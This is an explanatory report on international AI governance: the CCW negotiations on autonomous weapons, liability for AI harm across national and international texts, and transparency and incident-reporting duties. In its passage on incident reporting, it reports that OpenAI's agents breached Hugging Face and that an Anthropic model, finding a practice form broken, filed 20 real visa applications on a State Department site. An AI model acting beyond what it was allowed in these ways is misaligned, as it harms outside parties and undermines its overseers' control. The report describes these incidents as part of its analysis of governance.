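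In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. The first is that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Under others, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, autonomous weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control, and states should review new weapons for legality. The principles do not ban autonomous weapons or limit what they may attack. Most restate duties states already had, which helps explain why Russia and the United States both accepted them.

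In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The final phrase allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same document. The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. Versions from November 2024 onwards appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, so outsiders could follow much of the drafting.

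Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That is a majority of the body's 128 members, but the body decides by consensus, so it had no formal effect.

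### The last day of the expert group

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. On the last day of talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted, as 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Both that report and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarise an investigation by the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. The deleted passages required that:

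- weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- states take ethical considerations into account when using AI weapons;
- humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

The United States already required much of this at home. Its directive requires weapons to be reliable and their AI to be consistent with ethical principles. Even Trump's memorandum of June 2026, which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, requires systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But the Geneva draft's clause on reviewing targets may have gone further than American policy. The directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets after launch, so no person could check each target first.

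American practice cannot explain the objection to the other two clauses, because accepting them would have required little change. Timing may partly explain it. Trump's deadline for a new directive fell on 3 September, the day before the group finished, and the government had not published one by late September. Diplomats had reason to avoid agreeing to international wording that the new directive might contradict. The United States can also rewrite a directive alone, but it can change an adopted consensus text only if every other party agrees. Although the report was not binding, it could become the basis of a treaty. If Fearon is right, bargaining should be hardest over wording of this kind.

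谭 also reports that the changes were made in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. In models of consensus, every state has the same veto, but in practice a small delegation can't object to deletions it hasn't had time to read.

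The adopted text still went further than the 2019 principles. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account of the talks, lists measures that states should take to comply with humanitarian law. They should limit an operation's scale, target types, duration and geographical area, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' overreliance on the machine. The text kept the rule that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

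The text lost at least three safeguards that had been in the draft a few days earlier, but it kept the main principles of the last text that the same governments had approved and added practical limits. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the text does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

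The text's definition of the weapons also limits its scope. According to 日本時事新聞, it covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. A program that recommends targets for an officer to approve would therefore seem to be excluded, however quickly the officer approves them. The deleted clause on human review was the most relevant to such programs.

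### What each side wanted in November

On 16 November 2026, the parties began a review conference, which they hold about every five years. They had to decide what the expert group should do next.

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
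| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States made the usual case for soft law, arguing that governments could apply a non-binding document at once, without waiting for ratification, and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, disagrees with the last point. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support in the expert group, but the group's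 report did not include it.

Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations of any kind. Løvold describes both it and the United States as favouring voluntary guidelines over a protocol.

A clear majority supported a treaty, but the conference stalled on procedure before discussing one. Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. When decisions require consensus, a single government can block the procedural steps needed to discuss a clause, as well as the clause itself.

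### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the drafting through the final night. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on accounts from people inside closed meetings, but records the wording at each stage in unusual detail.

Schialer proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, 19 November, the proposal's main parts were all in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. The wording then changed several times, and each version made a binding result less certain. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. This became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then "an instrument containing binding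 and non-binding elements".

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Supporters had already given up any promise that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

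The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow negotiations. Other delegates suspected a tactic, but as Putnam pointed out, outsiders can rarely tell a real domestic constraint from an excuse. The other delegates conceded, so whether the constraint was real did not affect the outcome.

Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. Løvold also blames the United States, for weakening the text earlier in the week. Both accounts can be right. Under consensus, the most reluctant government can spare others the embarrassment of objecting. Once Russia had refused the word "negotiate", the United States did not need to, so the record does not show whether Washington would have accepted the two o'clock version. The official document identifies neither the states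 that objected during the conference nor their reasons.

Under the decision of 21 November, the expert group is to develop an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Both the group's report and any later decision to adopt a protocol require consensus, so Russia and the United States each have at least two more opportunities to block agreement.

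This is still a stronger mandate than the 2023 one, under which the group could only collect elements for a possible instrument. Supporters of a treaty were scathing because the mandate fell short of what they had asked for. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called it "an empty agreement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the number of states favouring negotiations was a strong signal.

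A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Russia and the United States would not have had to accept any new duty. Their opposition suggests they expect such a treaty to affect them anyway, for instance by making their weapons harder to justify or by changing what allies are willing to use alongside them.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the CCW, as others did with landmines. The argument against leaving is that the states whose weapons matter most would not join. Japan made this argument to the UN in 2024, saying that rules need countries with advanced technology to participate to be effective, and that it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel could have far stronger clauses than anything the CCW will adopt, but it would cover far fewer of the weapons.

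### What became of "meaningful human control"

Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons since 2013, when Article 36, a British organisation, began using the phrase. It became the most common term for what a treaty should protect, but the governments that build the weapons have mostly agreed to other wording.

| Text | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Responsible chain of human command and control |
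| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | "Appropriate care" |
| Paper by the CCW expert group's chairman, 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| CCW expert group's report, 2026 | Responsible human command and control |

The chairman's phrase was evidently a compromise. It combined the Americans' "judgment" with the campaigners' "control" and replaced "meaningful" with a qualifier that lets the requirement vary with the situation. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the adopted text, the human role is close to what it was in 2019.

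The choice between "appropriate judgment", "responsible command" and "meaningful control" matters because the terms apply at different moments. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. If the commander thought carefully about who else might be in the valley, that could count as appropriate judgment. Responsible command is even easier to establish, since an officer with the authority to order the attack did so. Meaningful control, as most campaigners use the term, would also require that the commander understands how the drone recognises a vehicle and that someone can step in if a school bus drives into the valley.

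Just Security considers "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous as the American phrase, and a treaty containing it would have needed further rules to specify what counts as such control. The 2026 text keeps some of those rules. The limits on area, duration and type of target would all apply to the drone in the example, and the commander should be able to call it back where feasible. But the text no longer requires the drone to behave predictably, and without predictable behavior a commander cannot know what those limits will achieve. The expert group resumes work on 1 March 2027, and any member can try to restore the requirement.

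## Liability for harm caused by AI

The Geneva text on autonomous weapons keeps responsibility with humans, as do most civilian AI agreements. But a person or company can be responsible for a machine's mistake without having to pay for it, and national law and the international texts differ most on payment.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to read X-rays, and the program misses a broken ankle. The patient walks on it for a month and ends up with a permanent limp. Under fault-based liability, she has to prove that someone was careless (perhaps the developer skipped a test, or hospital staff ignored a warning) and that the carelessness caused her injury. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness. For products, she usually has to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the limp, and the developer then pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.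 If the developer is accountable without being liable, it may have to keep records, explain the error to a regulator and correct the program, but the patient may get no compensation.

### What national law provides

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. The original directive covered movable goods and electricity, so lawyers disputed whether it applied to software sold on its own. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles the question by listing software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

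The revised directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by their software updates or by a failure to supply security updates.

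The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by a biased program could not claim under it, though the patient with the limp could. Companies can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may remove this defence.

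As of 5 December 2026, the 1985 rules still apply. Member states have until 9 December to put the revised directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Courts will therefore use both sets of rules for years.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have helped people suing under national fault-based rules, including the job applicant. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. The announcement came in the week that the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner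 responsible, denied yielding to American pressure and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive.

Other governments have passed narrower laws. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. In Great Britain, a 2018 act requires the insurer of an automated car to compensate people injured while the car was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the injured person doesn't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or the owner was to blame.

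### What "accountable" means at the OECD and the G20

The OECD and G20 texts of 2019 share a one-sentence principle on accountability. In the G20 version, AI actors "should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles, "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of art".

Two of the three qualifiers, role and "state of art", resemble ordinary liability law. Courts also consider a defendant's role, since a hospital that buys a program has different duties from the company that wrote it. "State of art" works much like the European defence for undiscoverable defects. The third qualifier, "context", has no clear counterpart and could be used to excuse almost any harm.

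The principle is therefore weaker than liability mainly because of what it omits, not because of these qualifiers. It doesn't specify to whom AI actors owe a duty, what kinds of harm trigger that duty, or what happens if they fail to meet it. The patient with the limp could cite the principle to criticise the developer but not to claim money. The closest either text comes to a remedy is the transparency principle, under which people harmed by an AI system should have enough information to challenge the result.

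When the OECD revised its recommendation in 2024, it expanded the accountability principle from one sentence to three paragraphs. Most of the added text expands duties on traceability and risk management that had been in the safety principle since 2019. The main new duty is to adopt "responsible business conduct". Traceable records could help an injured person prove a case. The revised principle is stronger by the measure used so far, but it still doesn't mention compensation or liability.

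Many of the governments that agreed to these texts already had strict liability for goods in their national laws. There is no evidence that any of them proposed a compensation clause at the OECD and had it rejected, so the OECD text may lack one only because nobody proposed it.

### What changed in UNESCO's clauses

UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), written by independent experts, included liability. Governments kept the subject when they negotiated the text in 2021 but changed most of the clauses.

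| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 | Outcome, September 2020 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | AI actors, always | Same | AI actors, "corresponding to their role" | Weakened |
| Liability laws | Governments should introduce or clarify them | Same | Same, but "where necessary" | Weakened |
| Legal personality | AI systems should not have it | Same | Same | Kept |
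| Harm to people | States ensure investigation, punishment and redress for users | Investigation and redress for users | Investigation and redress for anyone | Strengthened |
| Discrimination | No remedy | "Possibility" of a remedy | "Effective remedy" | Strengthened |
| Harm across borders | International agreements to redress it | "Possibility" of redress | Same | Kept |
| International legal framework for cooperation | States should consider one | States should develop one | None | Removed |

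In the September 2020 draft, UNESCO's experts wrote that liability for decisions based on an AI system "should always ultimately be attributable to AI actors". Taken literally, this goes further than European law, which excuses some defects. It is also very broad, because the draft counts end-users, programmers and universities as AI actors. Governments added the phrase "corresponding to their role in the life cycle of the AI system". This weakens the wording but probably makes the clause more sensible. It makes it easier for companies to blame each other, but it also protects a student who contributed some code or a nurse who followed the program's advice.

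The experts had already made the sentence less clear by changing "responsibility and liability" in their May version to "ethical responsibility and liability" in September. A government can now argue that "ethical" applies to both nouns, which would leave the sentence with no legal content.

Adding "where necessary" to the clause on liability laws made less difference than it might seem, because the earlier drafts already let a government "clarify the interpretation" of its existing law instead of passing a new one. In all three versions, the stated purpose of these laws is to attribute accountability, not to provide compensation.

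UNESCO's rule against giving AI systems legal personality kept its substance through every stage. Legal personality allows a company to own property, sign contracts and be sued. If an AI system had it, a developer could argue that an injured patient should sue the program, which has no money. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for advanced robots, but no major legal system treated AI systems as persons in 2021, so governments gave up nothing by agreeing not to. California's 2026 law has a similar effect on lawsuits and, unlike UNESCO's rule, binds the courts.

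The governments improved the experts' provision on redress. The September draft asked states to ensure that "harms caused to users" are investigated and redressed. The text that UNESCO adopted drops "to users", so it also covers a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car or a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening program. But the negotiators also changed "this duty of care" to "this commitment" in the same paragraph. In many countries, breaching a duty of care is grounds for a lawsuit, so at least some governments had reason to avoid the phrase.

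The experts dropped their most ambitious proposal before governments began negotiating. In May 2020 they called for international agreements to redress harm "caused by a company or user based in another" country. By September they had reduced this to a parenthesis about "the possibility of mitigation and redress of harm across borders". The governments kept the parenthesis but removed a separate paragraph asking states to develop an international legal framework for cooperation on AI. That paragraph did not mention liability, but such a framework would have been an obvious place for rules on cross-border claims.

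### Liability and remedy at the General Assembly

The zero draft of the Global Digital Compact, which the United Nations published in April 2024, mentioned liability twice. One passage promoted shared data policies that would help with "the determination of liabilities". The other encouraged agreements on "cross-border training, testing, liability and settlements" so that small and medium-sized companies could take part in the digital economy. Both were mainly about making trade in data and AI more predictable for businesses. Such an agreement might have helped an injured person indirectly by establishing which company was responsible, but neither passage called for compensation.

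Six weeks later, in Rev 1, the United Nations kept the passages on data policy and on small companies but removed both references to liability, and Rev 3 did not restore them. It is not clear that any government objected to the references. The co-facilitators rewrote much of the material on data at the same time and also cut a commitment to "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese-backed idea for easing data transfers. The references to liability were vague, and the co-facilitators may have removed them as part of the same cleanup.

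All three drafts of the United Nations compact called on technology companies to "provide access to effective remedy" for human rights abuses, in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard from 2011. Under those principles, a remedy can be money, an apology or a promise not to repeat the abuse. By July, the draft also committed governments to "establishing effective oversight and remedy mechanisms", which the zero draft had not done. The final compact includes both clauses.

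The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (March 2024), includes neither liability nor compensation in its list of 17 recommended measures. It does encourage states to promote human oversight of automated decisions. Its examples are reviewing the decisions and, "where appropriate and relevant", providing human alternatives to them or "effective redress and accountability" for the people they harm. A government could therefore follow this paragraph by reviewing decisions without offering redress.

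The United States proposed the resolution, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The number of sponsors suggests that few governments found the wording demanding. The Assembly's later civilian resolutions deal with helping developing countries and setting up the scientific panel and global dialogue, so they had less reason to address liability.

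### Whether liability disappears as membership grows

Adding members does not always weaken a text, since liability does not go from most prominent at the OECD and G20 to absent from the global bodies.

| Text | Membership of the body | Liability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, 2024 | 38 countries | None | Information to challenge a result |
| G20 principles, 2019 | 19 countries and the EU | None | Information to challenge a result |
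| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Almost all countries | AI actors are liable | States ensure redress |
| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | 193 countries | None in its list of measures | One option among several |
| Global Digital Compact, zero draft | 193 countries | Two passing mentions | Companies provide it |
| Global Digital Compact, Rev 3 | 193 countries | Both mentions gone | Companies and states provide it |

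UNESCO's text on liability is stronger than the OECD's, although UNESCO has about five times as many members. The Global Digital Compact lost its references to liability between two drafts, while its language on remedy became stronger. The number of member states stayed at 193, so it explains neither change.

None of the texts in the table is binding, so that can't explain why UNESCO's recommendation differs from the others. At most, the words "on a voluntary basis", which governments added in 2021, may have made some of them more willing to keep clauses that they would otherwise have cut.

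Expert authorship is a better explanation. UNESCO's 24 experts put liability in the first version, so anyone who disliked it had to propose an amendment and find support when governments met later, with an understanding that they would not weaken the text. Experts also wrote the OECD's first version, but that group included companies and government officials, and its chairman reportedly steered it towards what the United States could accept. At the General Assembly, the co-facilitators revised the compact between rounds, so they could drop a phrase without any government proposing its deletion in a meeting.

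The United States was only an observer at UNESCO in 2021 but a full member of the bodies behind all the other texts. This fits the idea that the most reluctant government determines how far an agreement goes, especially as American companies would be defendants in many of the largest claims. But no public draft records an American objection to a liability clause. American courts are unusually favorable to injured people, so the US government would have more reason to oppose claims in foreign courts than liability in general. China, which also has large AI companies, was a UNESCO member and accepted the liability clauses.

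The simplest explanation is that UNESCO's liability clauses required little. Nearly every country already had courts that could hold people and companies liable for harm, and none held machines liable, so a government could accept the clauses without changing anything. The proposals that would have required something new, such as agreements on cross-border harm, became vague or disappeared. This matches the earlier prediction that clauses requiring difficult changes are the least likely to survive, although the experts did some of the weakening themselves, perhaps because they expected governments to object.

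### Why liability is hard to agree on internationally

Liability requires a specific company to pay a specific sum, while the costs of a transparency commitment are uncertain and thinly spread. If a faulty program injured 1,000 people abroad and courts awarded each of them €50,000, the developer would owe €50 million to residents of other countries. Governments of countries with large AI industries can see that their companies would mostly pay and that other countries' citizens would mostly receive the money. Compensation has caused similar difficulty in agreements on climate and hazardous waste.

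An international clause would also depend on national courts, because no international court hears claims by injured people against companies. A patient in Brazil might win a case there against a California developer with no assets in Brazil. She would then have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to make this easier, but neither the United States nor China has joined it. Even between members, the convention's main rule on injuries covers a judgment only if the act that caused the harm took place in the country whose court decided the case. If the developer wrote the faulty code outside Brazil, that rule might not help her.

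Countries would also have to agree on causation. One company may train a general model, another may adapt it to read X-rays, and a hospital may then connect it to old scanners that produce poor images. If the program misses a fracture, each can plausibly blame the others. Legal systems differ on how much an injured person has to prove and when the burden of proof should shift to the companies.

Differences in national liability law can make agreement difficult even within the EU. Its members share a single market and a supreme court for EU law, and they can pass most legislation by qualified majority, so no single government can veto it. They revised their product liability rules, which they had harmonised almost 40 years earlier, but could not agree on the AI Liability Directive, which would have changed how courts apply each country's own rules on fault. A global negotiation would begin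 with wider legal differences and, in most forums, a consensus rule.

Governments have solved these problems in other industries. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, whose parties include the United States, China and the EU, an airline must compensate an injured passenger up to a fixed limit, even without proof of fault. The convention also lists the countries where the passenger may sue. But a ticket shows which airline is responsible, accidents are usually obvious, and airlines carry insurance. An AI developer may have no contract with the person its system harms, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program made the decision.

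### The case for leaving liability to national law

Some would argue that an international clause is unnecessary because injured people can already sue in their own countries. The OECD's preamble partly supports this view by stating that existing legal frameworks are already relevant to AI. It mentions consumer protection and human rights among these frameworks, but not product liability.

National law can also reach foreign companies. Under the EU's revised directive, someone injured by a non-EU manufacturer's product can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, so a patient in Lyon would not need to sue in California. National rules also let governments try different approaches, such as Britain's insurance scheme, before anyone knows which works best. A weak international clause could do harm if companies cited it as the agreed standard when lobbying against stronger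 national laws.

This argument is convincing for people in large markets with effective courts. It also helps explain why the EU did not have much reason to press for liability at the OECD or the G20. EU law already protected its residents and applied to companies that wanted to sell there. The Council of Europe's convention requires remedies for human rights violations, but it too leaves each party to provide them through its own legal system.

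The argument is weaker for someone in a small or poor country who uses a foreign AI service online. That person may have no importer or local office to sue, and their government may have too little bargaining power to make the developer open an office there. The experts' May 2020 proposal for agreements on cross-border harm would have helped such users most, but the adopted text mentions only the possibility of redress.

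## Transparency and disclosure

A patient whose broken ankle was missed by an AI system cannot complain about the system unless she knows the hospital used it. The hospital could tell her that an AI system read her X-ray and explain why it found no fracture. The developer could publish facts about the system, such as where its training images came from and how often it misses a fracture. If the system began missing many fractures, the developer could report this to a regulator.

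Most agreements use "transparency" to cover notice, explanation, publication and reporting to authorities. These duties inform different people, and some cost a company far more than others. An agreement can therefore drop most of them and still include a commitment called "transparency".

### What domestic laws require

| Kind of disclosure | Law | What a company must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
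| Notice | China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025 | That AI made a piece of content | Users and online platforms |
| Explanation | EU AI Act | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected |
| Publication | EU AI Act | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The public |
| Reporting to authorities | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

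China requires two labels on AI-generated content, one that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check for the hidden label and warn viewers, so the notice can follow a video after it leaves the app that made it. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies that supply chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious.

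The EU's right to an explanation covers decisions with serious effects in listed areas such as hiring and credit. A rejected job applicant could use it, but a patient probably could not, because most medical devices are on a different list. The EU has postponed its rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027, so the right still has little practical effect.

SB 53 also requires developers of the most capable models to publish a report with each new model on its intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose, points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create.

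Reporting to authorities is the newest of these duties, and governments are still working out what should trigger it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The likely reason is that the state's law, SB 53, counts only events that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI did notify the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) argues that the EU's law covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

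The US federal government is moving in the same direction. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process.

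### How the OECD's principle changed in 2024

The OECD's transparency principle of 2019 covered notice, explanation and a general form of publication. The 2024 revision changed most of it.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding of AI systems | AI actors provide information | Same, "including their capabilities and limitations" | Strengthened |
| Notice that a system is in use | AI actors provide it, including at work | Same | Kept |
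| Explanation of an output | People affected can understand it | Adds sources of data and processes, but only "where feasible and useful" | Strengthened and weakened |
| Challenging an output | Based on plain information about factors and logic | Based on unspecified information | Weakened |
| Traceability | Part of the safety principle | Part of the accountability principle | Moved |

The 2024 text made the explanation clause stronger for some systems but may have made it weaker for others. A bank that scores loan applicants on a dozen factors can easily explain a refusal, and the applicant should now also learn where the data came from. But if a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its developer may reply that nobody can trace the answer to particular data, and the 2024 text may then excuse the developer from explaining the answer at all.

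The 2019 text already had a similar loophole. Everything in the principle had to be "appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art", so a developer could always argue that an explanation was beyond current technology. "Feasible" mostly allows the same argument, but "useful" also allows a developer to argue that an explanation wouldn't be useful, and the text doesn't specify who decides. The new list of things to explain ends in "and/or logic", which arguably lets a company choose the easiest item.

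The revision weakened protections slightly more for people harmed by a system. The 2019 text called for giving them plain information on the factors and logic behind a decision so that they could challenge it. The revision moved that detail into the explanation clause, where the new feasibility qualifier applies. The duty to help people challenge an output has no such qualifier of its own, but a company might try to satisfy it with little more than a complaints form.

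The OECD's summary of the revision describes these edits as "clarifying the information AI actors should provide" and doesn't mention the qualifier. The qualifier is reasonable on technical grounds, because the 2019 text was written before chatbots were in wide use, and large language models are much harder to explain than credit scores. The revision also added "content" to the clause, so it now covers what generative systems produce. Governments may have accepted the wider scope only because of the qualifier, but no public draft shows such a trade.

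Traceability means keeping records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system. The OECD moved this duty with almost no change in wording, so the outcome is "moved and kept". The purpose of the records has changed from keeping a system safe to helping AI actors answer for it. The records should allow "responses to inquiry", which is the closest the recommendation comes to requiring reports to authorities. A company could therefore comply by keeping good records and waiting for a regulator to ask for them.

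The revision roughly fits the prediction that governments mostly keep or strengthen a consensus text when they revise it. Here, they left the notice provision unchanged, asked for additional general information and added an exception where compliance was hardest.

### UNESCO and the General Assembly

UNESCO's experts wrote in their September 2020 draft that people "have the right to be aware" when a decision rests on an AI algorithm and may ask companies or public bodies to explain it. In the text that governments adopted in 2021, people "should be fully informed" and "should have the opportunity" to request an explanation. The adopted wording is weaker in form because a right implies that someone has a matching duty.

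Governments asked for more in substance. Their version of UNESCO's recommendation also covers decisions that AI only informed, such as a judge's sentence based partly on a risk score. It adds that people should have access to the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and be able to put their case to a named member of staff who can correct it. A company can't provide this with just a notice on its website. Of the international texts compared here, UNESCO's goes furthest on explanation, though governments also made the whole recommendation voluntary.

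The experts wrote that transparency "may also require" sharing code or datasets where they foresaw serious harm to human rights. Governments kept this provision almost intact. The word "may" leaves the decision open. Neither version specifies who would receive the code or includes a request for companies to report incidents to a regulator.

The General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 encourages "notice and explanation" for systems that make or support decisions about users. The Biden White House had made "Notice and Explanation" one of five principles in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding guide, and the United States sponsored the resolution. The commitment moved from a national text to one for 193 countries largely intact, but the resolution leaves out the blueprint's lengthy explanation of what a good notice contains.

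The resolution also encourages labels or watermarks for AI-generated content, "where technically feasible and appropriate". It favours ways for users and outside parties to report faults and misuse but, unlike domestic law, doesn't ask developers to report anything to a government.

The adopted text of the Global Digital Compact similarly commits governments to promote transparency in AI systems and calls on companies to label AI-generated material. It also calls on social media platforms to be more open about their recommendation algorithms and to give users a way to report violations. Neither the zero draft nor the adopted text provides for companies to report AI incidents to an authority. The 2025 resolution on the scientific panel and global dialogue lists transparency only as a topic for governments to discuss, and the G20's 2026 texts mostly apply the word to governments.

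### How the Hiroshima reports work

The most detailed international arrangement comes from the G7, a much smaller group of seven rich democracies. The group began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, and by December its governments had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

The code's 11 actions include publishing a system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, marking AI-generated content where technically feasible, and sharing information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers. These actions cover notice, publication and a loose form of reporting to authorities, but the code does not include explaining decisions to the people they affect.

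In March 2024 G7 ministers committed to monitoring the code and asked the OECD to work out how. Their request covered only "organisations choosing to implement it", according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in Paris in February 2025.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation first decides whether to report on one model, the whole company or a mixture, then answers questions in seven groups, from risk assessment to content marking. The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions and no page limit. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages the organisation to update them each year, but its website warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit.

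By 30 November 2026 the website listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. At least 15 of the organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Japanese organisations filed nine of the 2025 reports. French organisations filed none that year but ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of a revised questionnaire. Some of them may have reported partly to support their government's diplomacy.

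Several large developers are missing from the list of reports. More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to use the revised version, according to OECD (2026). Amazon and Mistral were among them, but neither had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. Amazon had filed a report in 2025. Neither Meta nor any Chinese company has ever appeared on the list. The first version was open only to organisations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that had adhered to the OECD's recommendation, which excluded organisations based in China.

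### What the reports leave out

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the organisations' answers informative but "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations didn't clearly separate current practices from plans. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. They tended to say they had a policy on privacy without describing how they kept personal details out of training data.

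The problem was partly the wording of the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something and so encouraged it to answer yes. Some companies gave links to their own web pages instead of answers, and those pages can change after the report appears.

The disclosures varied widely in length. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages from Microsoft, 14 from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, and 10 from Anthropic. Page count is a poor measure of quality, but a reader comparing two developers' safety tests may find several pages on one and only a link for the other.

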